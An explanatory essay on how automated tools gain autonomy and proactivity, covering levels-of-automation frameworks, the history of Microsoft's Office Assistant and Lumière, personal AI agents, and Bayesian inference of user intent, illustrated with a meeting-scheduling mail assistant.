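# From supervised tools to tools that anticipate: how automation gains autonomy, and how people come to rely on it

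## What it means for a tool to act on its own

Automation means that a machine does part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include dishwashers, spreadsheet formulas, aircraft autopilots and programs that sort mail. These tools differ in how much direction they need from a person before they act. Some do nothing without a command, while others take a rough instruction and work out the steps. A growing number infer what people want from what they are doing, and start before anyone asks. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have followed this shift since the 1970s. Interface designers took it up in the 1990s, and it is now a practical matter for anyone who gives an AI assistant access to their inbox.

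Suppose an assistant reads its user's mail and arranges meetings, and a colleague writes to ask for half an hour to discuss the budget, "maybe Wednesday afternoon". The simplest version of the assistant only opens the calendar when the user clicks on it. A second version finds the request in the message and suggests Wednesday at three, which the user can accept or ignore. A third prepares the appointment and invitation, then sends the invitation when the user presses a button. The last version books the meeting, replies to the colleague and tells the user what it did.

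These steps are small as long as the software reads the message correctly. But suppose the colleague meant Wednesday of next week and the software picks this week. With the first version, the user reads the message, so the software can't make this mistake. With the second, the mistake takes only a glance to catch. With the third, the user has to notice it before pressing the button, perhaps the tenth such button that morning. With the fourth, the colleague already has an invitation for the wrong day, and the user finds out by reading the report closely or when nobody else comes to the meeting.

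Software of this sort existed by 1999, when *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside Outlook, the company's mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment, depending on that estimate and on how bad a mistake would be. If it could not find a definite time in the text, it opened the calendar at the likely day, week or month instead. The user could also set it to act only on a click. LookOut therefore covered roughly the first three versions, but not the fourth, since the user still corrected and saved the result.

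### Autonomy, capability and proactivity

The four versions differ in who does what, but they could all read mail equally well, and a developer could build them around the same AI model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their account in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on this distinction between autonomy and capability. They use "agent" to mean a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as a web browser or a mailbox. An agent's autonomy is how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, which can be anything from direct control to light supervision. Its capability is how well it performs its tasks, which developers mostly measure with benchmarks, standard sets of test problems.

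In Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent that does very well on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent with only a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day, working through sums that nobody looks at. They use the calculator specifically to illustrate low *agency*, their word for the capacity to carry out intended actions, which a short list of tools restricts, but they make the same point about weak agents on simple, well-defined tasks. Offices have plenty of similar cases. A script that copies a folder to a backup disk every night can do nothing else, but it may run for years after the person who wrote it has left.

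Feng and colleagues grant that capability may influence autonomy, and developers seem freer to restrict a capable agent than to let a weak one act alone. Restricting a capable agent takes only an approval button. Letting a weak one act alone makes sense only where the task is as fixed as the nightly backup. If the fourth version were poor at reading mail, it would schedule meetings nobody wanted. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is wise, but someone at the company that builds the tool decides how much it gets, whether or not they think of it as a decision.

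Neither term covers who starts the interaction. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so their account of autonomy assumes that a request already exists. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), writing at Google Labs about coding agents, use autonomy for acting without supervision and proactivity for deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. If a user types "find half an hour with her this week" and hears nothing more until the meeting is in the calendar, the assistant is autonomous but not proactive. The second version of the mail assistant is proactive with hardly any autonomy, since it offers a time unasked and can then do nothing without the user. Feng and colleagues include such a tool at their lowest level of autonomy, where a sample agent suggests search queries as the user opens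 a browser but acts on a suggestion only after the user approves it.

It is hard to say whether a tool that runs on a schedule acts on its own. Suppose the mail assistant runs at seven each morning and lists every message that asks for a meeting. Nobody asked for this morning's list, but a person did set the time. Bui and Evangelopoulos put such tools on a middle level, "scheduled", between reactive agents, which run only when prompted, and "situation-aware" agents, which must follow events continuously, weigh the benefit of a message against the disruption of interrupting, treat silence as an option, and adjust to how the particular user responds. They compared five coding agents already on the market and rated one reactive and four scheduled. They found no documentation that any of the five estimated how disruptive an interruption would be or counted silence as an action. The comparison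 relies on public documents, so a company could have such a mechanism without having written about it. It is still useful because product announcements often call a tool "proactive" when it has little more than a timer.

### Machines under supervision

People first worked out how to oversee a partly independent machine because they could not be where the machine was. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, recounts the early history in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on space robotics. Around 1945, Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that copied the movements of an operator's hand, so that someone outside a sealed "hot cell" could handle the radioactive material inside. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the arms' cables and metal tapes, and closed-circuit television replaced the window, so the operator could be any distance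 away.

A radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and as long again to return, so an operator who steers by the picture is always correcting a position that the arm has already left. Operators could work around this by moving the arm a little, waiting to see the result, and moving it again. Laboratory experiments had shown the problem of delay by 1965, and the lunar craft Surveyor then demonstrated it on a real mission. Under supervisory control, the person instead sends goals, limits and plans to a computer at the far end, which carries them out using its own sensors and reports back on progress and trouble. Sheridan notes that this helps even without a delay, wherever a machine must react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid dropping what it holds.

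Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to work on the sea floor and proposed a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still cite. The autopilot is a more familiar case. The pilot sets a heading and altitude, then watches while the machine moves the control surfaces.

Watching is only part of supervision. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The user of the fourth version of the mail assistant does all six. The user decides which meetings it may book, tells it so, reads its reports, works out why a colleague turned up on the wrong day, fixes the booking and changes the instructions. A user who stops typing appointments takes on this work instead, perhaps without realising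 it.

### The Office Assistant

Users of office software in the 1990s had a different problem. They could not find features their programs already had. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Microsoft Office at the time, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that customers wrote in to request features the product already included. For hard tasks, people asked the one colleague who had mastered the software. Microsoft set out to build the help of this "guru" into the product. Office 97 introduced the Office Assistant, an animated character, by default a paperclip that people came to call Clippy. It answered typed questions, delivered routine messages such as reminders to save a file, and offered advice unprompted. When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, it offered to help write a letter.

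Sinofsky calls that offer "really the mistake". The software had the user's goal right, since someone who types "Dear Ms Jones" is presumably writing a letter. But the rule could not establish whether the writer wanted help, and most people who can begin a letter can finish one. Those who accepted got a complicated series of dialog boxes full of options that, by Sinofsky's account, mostly went unused. In Gizmodo's *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, a researcher of people's social responses to technology complained that Clippy made the same offer at every "Dear", which would be very rude in a person.

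The research behind the Assistant had taken more care. Lumière, a Microsoft Research project, estimated what help a user might need and, separately, how likely the user was to welcome an interruption. Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, describes prototypes that showed the likeliest help in a small window only when the estimated likelihood that the user would want assistance passed a threshold. The user could adjust the threshold with a slider between "bother me less" and "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it went away. Little of this reached customers. The shipped Assistant used its probabilistic part only when the user turned to it for help, and a much simpler set of rules decided when the character popped up with tips. Horvitz writes that as soon as his group heard of the plan, it feared the rules would distract people. In the year of the release, Salon (1997) reported him playing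 down how clever the product was, saying that it guessed a question's subject from keywords. The article's line "The Assistant is watching you" presented the whole idea as faintly sinister.

Sinofsky does not accept that using more of the research would have saved the feature. He argues that Office had too many commands for software of the time to guess well from a user's clicks, and that even a human expert looking over someone's shoulder struggles to judge when to speak. Both men have a stake in the story, and because Office shipped with the simple rules, we have no comparison to settle the disagreement. Neither man defends the rule about letters in his account.

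Timing may not have been the only problem either. For his Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment to learn whether the idea or its execution was at fault. He found that people's reactions to on-screen agents depended on the agent's label, whether it looked like a character, and whether it followed ordinary etiquette. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes him calling Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do". Microsoft's own tests had given little warning. Sinofsky says his team did more usability testing on the Assistant than it had on any other feature, and that participants often praised it. Perhaps people's first reactions to an animated paperclip in a laboratory are a poor guide to how they will feel after seeing it hundreds of times at work. Microsoft switched the Assistant off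 by default in Office XP and removed it from Office 2007.

### From thermostats to personal agents

The next successful tools to act without being asked did smaller jobs. The Nest Learning Thermostat, on sale from 2011, built a heating schedule from its owner's adjustments and then followed it without instructions. A wrong guess might leave the house chilly for half an hour, and turning the dial to fix it gave the device another example to learn from. Phone assistants handled a far wider range of tasks but mostly waited for requests. Apple's Siri, released the same year, answered spoken requests, though Google Now soon began to show things like when to leave for an appointment without being asked.

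Language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, made software much better at interpreting ordinary messages. According to Bui and Evangelopoulos, researchers first got these models to combine reasoning with actions in other programs, then gave them access to code repositories. Companies later put the resulting agents where programmers already worked. More independence did not by itself get the agents' work accepted. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite an analysis by Li, Zhang and Hassan of 456,000 code changes proposed by five such agents. The changes came faster than people's but were accepted less often. By early 2026, several coding agents could also start work on a schedule or in response to an event, without a prompt.

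In autumn 2026 the big AI companies brought the idea to the general public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent in early September, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* followed three weeks later. By late October, Shao (2026) reported a three-way race in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes a tool much like the mail assistant: it handles the user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, and sends a message when something needs the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices without being asked that the price of a television the user bought weeks ago has dropped, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only after the user approves. These are sales descriptions,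 so they are good evidence only of what the companies are aiming for.

The value of such a tool depends on whether it can know what its user wants and whether the user can still tell when it is wrong. Its makers can't settle either question by saying so. Even a tool that correctly guessed its user was writing a letter offered help at the wrong moment. And if the user doesn't notice a mistake, the first person to find it may be a colleague who receives an invitation for the wrong Wednesday.

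## Deciding which parts of a task to automate, and how far

Choosing among the four versions of the mail assistant assumes that software should help arrange meetings, which may not be necessary. If most of the messages come from people asking when the user is free, the user could publish a page of free half-hours and let visitors book one, so that neither a person nor a machine has to interpret phrases like "maybe Wednesday afternoon".

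*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) human-factors design standard, allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the performance of the whole system without reducing the person's involvement, awareness or performance. The FAA's reason is that automation can distract people, add to their work, bore them or make them complacent, even when it was introduced to reduce their workload. Taken literally, the rule would forbid most of what people want from automation, since they let software book a meeting so that they can be less involved. But it rightly requires designers to show that the user benefits even after counting the time spent checking the machine's work.

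The oldest method for choosing which parts to hand over is to compare what people and machines do well. Fitts and colleagues drew up a list of these strengths in 1951, and researchers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the machine's strengths include responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that such comparisons need measurements of how people would perform under the conditions of each new design. They quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will", and they think he has been right so far. The list also goes out of date as machines improve. For example, interpreting a loosely worded message was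 a job for people until language models could do it.

### Delegating a task or keeping hold of it

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated in public whether software should act for its users. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Maes led the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents both of their arguments, which designers of AI assistants still make.

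Maes argued that people delegate when they have more to keep track of than they can manage, and that software should let them. Twenty years earlier, users knew where every file was because they had put it there, and nothing changed unless they changed it. But the Web changed all the time, and she thought nobody could draw a useful picture of it. Many of the people about to use it could not program a video recorder. Her agents learned a person's habits and interests, acted without being asked, kept running while the person did something else, and adjusted as those interests changed. One of them, Letizia, read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out pages the user might like. Another, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only near the end of the two months it had to sell.

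Maes argued that people would still want agents for jobs they don't want to do themselves, even though some people thought a good enough interface would make agents unnecessary. She would not repair her own car engine however good the controls were, and she accepted that she would never learn about engines that way, because she wanted to learn about other things. But she said users had to understand what an agent did and be able to take back control. She had also concentrated on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

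Shneiderman wanted people to keep control of the task. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users point at what they want, act in small steps they can reverse, and see the result within a tenth of a second. One of his examples showed the cases of 4,700 young offenders as marks on a screen, arranged by age and by how many days the authorities took to decide on a treatment plan. Some of the marks formed lines, which his team first took for a bug. When they clicked on these marks, they found that one county had brought in a group on the same day for possessing drugs, and that the authorities had settled all their treatment plans together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate such a pattern. This is a good argument when people discover what they are looking for only by exploring, but it is weaker for arranging a meeting,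 where the user knows the goal from the start.

He also argued that people will take responsibility for results only if they feel in control and can predict what the software will do. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure how an automatic system will behave tend to switch it off, perhaps in an emergency where it would help. ACM CHI (1997), announcing the second debate, summarized his side's view that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

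Maes countered that Shneiderman's own autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the debate, and almost every picture was useless because the camera focused on the middle of the frame, where there was a poster in the background. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer might share the rest. It is just as hard to divide the blame when an assistant invites a colleague for the wrong Wednesday.

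Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman was happy for software to adapt out of sight, as a computer does when it decides where on a disk to store a file, so long as what the user saw stayed predictable. Maes attributed part of their remaining disagreement to the problems they had chosen. Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were occasional visitors to a disorderly Web. That seems right, and it makes the mail assistant a hard case, because its material is about as disorderly as the Web but a wrong invitation to a client does much more harm than a dull web page.

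Neither debater presented a trial in which people did the same task both ways, though Shneiderman ended by calling for proper studies of real users. He also considered conversation with computers in ordinary language a failure, which was fair in 1997 but isn't now. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that judgment.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that high automation and high human control can go together. Designers had long placed the two at opposite ends of a single line, so that more of one meant less of the other. He put them on separate axes instead. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated, yet it lets the surgeon cut more precisely. He allowed that some tasks belong at the extremes. An airbag must work without human control because a person has no time to act, and someone playing the piano wants no automation because they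 want to play it themselves.

In his account, too much automation or too much human control is dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the system, and the pilots had not been trained to override it. Too much human control can be deadly as well, so aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

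The two axes are not fully independent, because any single decision still involves a trade-off. An assistant that picks the time of a meeting takes that choice away from the user. The surgical robot avoids the trade-off because the surgeon decides where to cut while the machine refines the movement. A designer who wants a lot of both therefore has to divide the task into parts and decide how far to automate each.

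### Ten levels, then four stages

The single line that Shneiderman rejected comes in large part from the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version of the levels that later researchers mostly use and gives the mail assistant's equivalent for each.

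| Level | What the computer does | What the mail assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Leaves the user to read the message and fill in the calendar |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Shows every free half-hour that week |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows three good times |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests Wednesday at three |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the invitation when the user presses a button |
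| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | Sends the invitation after ten minutes unless the user cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Books the meeting and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Books the meeting and keeps a log the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Books the meeting and reports only what it rates as important |
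| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Books meetings whatever the user wants |

The numbers rank the levels but don't measure how far apart they are. Moving from level two to level three only shortens a list of options. Moving from level five to level six changes what happens when the user doesn't respond. A user who is away at lunch is treated as refusing the invitation at level five and as agreeing to it at level six. At levels seven to nine, the assistant always acts without consent, and only the reporting differs. Critics have complained that the scale doesn't tell designers how to use it, and Sheridan replies in his book that he and Verplank never intended it to. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan as surprised that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

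A single level of automation also can't describe an assistant that reads all the mail unasked but never sends anything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, solved this by separating four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. They meant the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it, and can add new coordination tasks.

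Their procedure starts with a provisional level of automation for each function. Designers then consider how that level would affect the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, and skill at doing the job by hand. If the effects look bad, they change the level and reassess. They then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and adjust the level again. This order keeps designers from treating a low error rate as sufficient reason to automate. But reliability also affects complacency, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, so designers may have to repeat the process.

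For the mail assistant, gathering information can be almost fully automatic. It can read every incoming message and the whole calendar without waiting for a command, because a user who has to point out each relevant message has already done much of the work. But it should leave every message in the inbox. If it hides messages it classifies as irrelevant, the user can't notice a request it missed.

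Analysis can also be highly automated, but with more caution. At this stage the assistant turns "maybe Wednesday afternoon" into a date and looks for clashes, and any mistake carries into the later stages. The assistant can easily show the colleague's words next to the date, which keeps the user aware of what it is relying on. If the words could mean either of two Wednesdays, it should show both dates.

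Choosing a meeting time calls for level three or four. The calendar doesn't record that the user works poorly after lunch, or that this colleague says "the budget" when raising something that will take an hour. Picking one of three suggested times takes little work and means the user has at least looked at the week. Someone who has chosen none of next week's meetings may not know what is in it. Loss of skill matters less here than it would for a pilot, since few people would mind getting worse at comparing calendars.

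The final stage includes two actions that need different levels of automation. The assistant can put a provisional entry in the user's own calendar at level seven, because nobody else sees it and the user can delete it. Invitations to other people should stay at level five, because a colleague who has moved a dentist's appointment to make the meeting does not get the original time back when a correction arrives.

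Reliability and the consequences of mistakes may still change these choices. Suppose the user gets twenty requests for meetings a week and the assistant gets the date right 95% of the time. On average one invitation a week is wrong, and the user has to catch it among nineteen that are fine, so approval at level five protects the user less than it seems to. Suppose also that five of the twenty requests are ambiguous and that these produce four-fifths of the mistakes. If the assistant asked for approval only on those five, the user would have a quarter as many to check, but about one wrong invitation would go out unseen every five weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on who gets the invitation, so the designer might reasonably allow it for the user's own team but not for clients. A designer would need real numbers in place of these invented ones, and the four-stage model doesn't supply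 them.

### What is left for the user to do

The ten levels mainly describe what the computer does, while Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The roles below are theirs, but the example is the mail assistant rather than their agent that researches the economic effects of AI.

| Role | What the user can still do | With the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plan and run the work, call for help, approve anything the agent suggests | The user finds a time and has the assistant draft the invitation |
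| Collaborator | Edit the plan, share out the tasks, take over the agent's part at any moment | The user picks the time while the assistant drafts, and can rewrite the draft |
| Consultant | Answer questions, comment, pause the work, request changes | The assistant arranges the meeting and checks whether the user would prefer to wait for the new figures |
| Approver | Say beforehand which actions need approval, clear obstacles, accept or refuse | The assistant does everything but stops before writing to a client |
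| Observer | Read the log, switch the agent off | The assistant does everything, and the user can only watch or stop it altogether |

A person who moves from collaborator to consultant may lose the ability to edit the agent's work directly. A collaborator who spots the wrong Wednesday can correct it, while a consultant may have to send the agent a message and then check that the agent interpreted the message correctly. The ten-level scale misses this difference because it doesn't cover whether a person can take over halfway through.

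The assistant's fourth version books the meeting and reports afterwards. Its user can still cancel a meeting and change the instructions, so they are an approver with very little to approve, not an observer in this sense. Feng and colleagues think the risks of an agent with only an observer may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complicated that a person's interventions would make it worse. They recommend the approver role for tasks with many small decisions, but worry that users will approve things without looking and that an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential.

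They also propose a test for finding an agent's level, which could support certificates of how much autonomy it may have. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a person helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the least help that was enough determines the level. This fits badly with their own distinction between autonomy and capability, because the test mostly measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much its developer lets people give. A weak agent built to run all day without a user would fail the first round, so the test could not place it at the top level, even though its developer had given the user nothing to do.

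Users often don't know which role they have. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and they treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which agents differ. They cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it. An approver who believes they are a collaborator may wait for a chance to edit the invitation and never get one.

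### The driving levels and what they leave out

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in J3016, and US road-safety regulators have adopted them. At level zero the driver does everything. At level one the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level two it helps with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level three the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when it signals. At level four the car needs no driver within set areas and weather conditions, and at level five it needs no driver anywhere.

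These levels are useful for settling who is supposed to be watching the road, but they don't describe everything automatic in a car well. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the car's speed or steering. Shneiderman calls the scale misleading because it implies that a car can gain automation only as its driver loses control. A car's level also doesn't predict how its driver will behave after an hour with nothing to do.

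Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who study how people and machines work together, think the problem is grading the machine by itself. They propose that designers start from what the person and the machine need from each other. Each must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when something has to change. To find where these needs arise, designers carry out an interdependence analysis. They break the job into small steps and list what each step requires. For each requirement, they judge whether each party could meet it alone, meet it alone but not reliably, only contribute, or do nothing. They then consider whether help from the other party would make the step faster or more reliable, or is necessary to do it at all.

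The assistant can usually work out alone which Wednesday the colleague meant, but it sometimes gets it wrong, and a quick check by the user could catch the mistake. To check, the user has to be able to see the words the assistant relied on. The user also needs to know in advance which meetings the assistant will book without asking, and needs a way to correct "this week" to "next week" that changes both the calendar and the invitation. The assistant also needs to know what the user has arranged elsewhere. If the user agrees by phone to a lunch, the assistant has to find out before it books something else for that hour.

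Two assistants at level seven can differ in all of this. Both might book the meeting and report it afterwards, but one reports only "Budget, Wednesday, 3 pm" and the other adds the colleague's sentence. The second assistant's user is far more likely to catch the mistake. The method takes a lot of work, and its results apply to one design, so the next designer can't use them to know what to expect from a different design. Shneiderman agrees with Johnson and his colleagues about levels but rejects the idea of computers as teammates. Designers don't need to settle that disagreement to check whether the user can see, predict and redirect what the assistant does.

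### Whether levels predict performance

Levels of automation would still be worth keeping if they predicted how people perform. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported that David Kaber of North Carolina State University raised the question in the opening paper of a journal's special issue on how researchers study human-automation interaction. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given conflicting results and that models of how people process information might not describe operators in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the levels and make them finer. He argued that they were handy, that the field had nothing better to offer designers, and that the SAE standard was evidence that people found them useful.

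Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended them. Wickens, who had helped write the four-stage model, argued that simpler or more elaborate versions of it could address some of Kaber's concerns. His version combines stage and level into one "degree of automation", which rises as automation reaches later stages and higher levels. It predicts that more automation will improve routine work and reduce workload, but leave people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation fails.

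Jamieson and Skraaning replied that too little of the evidence came from people skilled in the tasks being tested. The main support was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. Fourteen of the experiments used only students, and in one of the other four, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning considered those four together with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the five experiments, worse in another, and no different in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, operators with more automation were more aware of the situation, although the model predicts that they would be less aware.

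This undermines confidence in the prediction for expert work but does not refute it. The method of comparison counts two results as equal unless the difference is statistically significant. Experiments with pilots or reactor operators tend to be small, so some results may count as equal only because too few people took part. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method. Only one of the five studies measured how well people did after returning to manual work, where a warning about high automation matters most. Jamieson and Skraaning grant that levels of automation may predict performance in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Arranging meetings is that simple, but people do it for years, in between other things, and no experiment in this dispute resembles those conditions.

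The reports from practice that Jamieson and Skraaning cite are harder to attribute to small samples. An FAA working group found that several airlines had begun with policies that defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. With experience, the airlines concluded that autopilot features don't fit into a series of levels, since pilots can select them separately and in different combinations, and they rewrote the policies to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker whose group had discussed the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. These are anecdotes, and Jamieson and Skraaning chose them to support their argument, but the airlines and the speaker's group had tried to use the levels and had no theory of their own to defend.

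### What designers can still use

The levels remain a good way to list the possibilities. A team arguing over whether its assistant should "just handle" invitations may not have noticed that the assistant could suggest three meeting times, or wait before sending the invitation so that the user can cancel. Going through the ten levels turns up these options in a few minutes. But the airlines' experience and the four-stage model both suggest choosing a level for each thing the tool does, rather than one for the whole product. For the mail assistant, that meant treating an entry in the user's own calendar differently from an invitation to someone else.

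The harm a mistake could do and whether the action can be undone are a better guide to the upper limit on automation than the assistant's general quality. Maes kept to tasks where mistakes did little harm, and Parasuraman and colleagues made the consequences of a wrong action one of their criteria, so the advocate of agents and the human-factors researchers largely agree. A designer can apply this before knowing exactly how often the assistant is wrong. The assistant can act without asking if the user can undo the action completely and nobody else will have seen it. If other people will have acted on it by the time anyone notices a mistake, the user should see it first, along with whatever the assistant based it on.

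None of this predicts how a particular group of users will behave, and the dispute over levels gives little reason to think a finer scale would. Designers have to watch people use the tool in their own work, long enough for the novelty to wear off. They may also find questions that aren't about levels. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance. An office that shares a mail assistant will face a similar question when two people tell it to book the same room.

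## Inferring what the user wants

A mail assistant can record that its user read a message, scrolled back to the second line and opened the calendar, but not why they did so. The user may want to arrange a meeting, or may only be checking whether they can go home early. Because several goals usually fit the same behaviour, software that infers user intent (the goal a person has at a given moment, stated or not) should assign a probability to each possible goal.

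### From one click to a probability

Suppose one message in five leads this user to arrange a meeting. When they want a meeting they open the calendar nine times out of ten, and when they don't they open it anyway one time in ten. The user has just read a message and opened the calendar. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that they want a meeting:

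$$P(G\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E\mid G)\,P(G)+P(E\mid \text{not }G)\,P(\text{not }G)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8}\approx 0.69$$

Here $G$ is the goal of arranging a meeting and $E$ is the evidence, the open calendar. Counting messages gives the same answer. Out of 100 messages, 20 lead to a meeting, and the user opens the calendar after 18 of those. The user also opens it after 8 of the other 80 messages, so 18 of the 26 openings come from a user who wants a meeting.

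The probability depends heavily on how often the user has that goal. For someone who arranges a meeting after only one message in twenty, the same click implies a 32% chance that they want to arrange one. A designer who applies numbers from a manager's inbox to a programmer's will build an assistant that often offers to arrange meetings the programmer doesn't want.

If phrases like "maybe Wednesday afternoon" are five times as common in messages that lead to meetings as in other messages, finding one raises the probability of a meeting from 69% to 92%. But that calculation assumes the phrase and the click are independent clues. The assistant may be counting one clue twice, because people tend to look at the calendar when a message names a day, whether or not they intend to schedule anything.

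### Lumière and LookOut

Getting the numbers for the formula is harder than writing the formula. In *The Lumière Project*, the Microsoft research behind the Office Assistant, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) got most of these numbers from human experts. Before building anything, they tested whether people could work out what a user needed. Users worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel, believing that an experimental help system was following what they did. An expert in another room was actually watching a copy of the screen and typing the advice, without knowing what the tasks were.

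The experts could work out what users wanted, sometimes with a sudden "Aha!" after a period of confusion, but they were mostly unsure of the goal and of whether help would be worth giving. Wrong guesses did harm because users took the advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The expert then took this as a sign that the guess had been right and sent more of the same advice. Any software that learns from behaviour can make the same mistake, because its own suggestions change the behaviour it learns from. With practice, the experts became more cautious, breaking their advice into small steps and beginning it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

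These sessions also showed the researchers which signs to look for, including searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of work, undoing an action, closing a dialog box right after opening it, and doing something the long way round. Because each sign is weak evidence alone, Lumière combined them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link factors that influence one another and each factor has a table of probabilities. In one small example, a user who would welcome help is more likely to pause, but so is a distracted user. A pause is therefore stronger evidence that someone is stuck when it follows a search through the menus.

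Excel supplied only clicks, keystrokes and the state of its files, so the team wrote a small language for turning them into meaningful events, such as "did nothing for a set time after scrolling". The language could also lengthen or shorten time periods to match how fast a person worked, so that a slow typist would not seem to be in constant difficulty.

Because people's goals change while they work, the team made older evidence count for less. For some actions, experts set a half-life, measured in the number of actions the user had taken since. If the half-life is five actions, a menu search from ten actions ago has about a quarter of its original effect. This works well when goals drift gradually, but it adjusts more slowly when someone abandons a chart and starts on the budget, because the evidence about the chart fades only as they work on the new task.

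The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It recognised some 600 terms in typed questions and multiplied the probabilities from the words by those from the user's actions, with weights, so that recent actions could help it interpret a vague question. It also kept a record of which tasks the user had mastered. The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped covered thousands of goals, but it used only a few recent, simple actions and kept no record of the user's skills. When someone typed a question, it ignored their recent actions, which were often the best clue to what the question meant.

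LookOut, the scheduling program for Outlook, had to recognise only one goal, so Horvitz could replace the experts' estimates with examples. He trained a linear support vector machine on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. This type of text classifier learns a weight for each feature of a text and scores a new message by adding up the weights of its features. LookOut converted the score into the probability that the user would want the calendar. That probability depends on more than the message's topic, since few people want their calendar when they read the minutes of last week's meeting.

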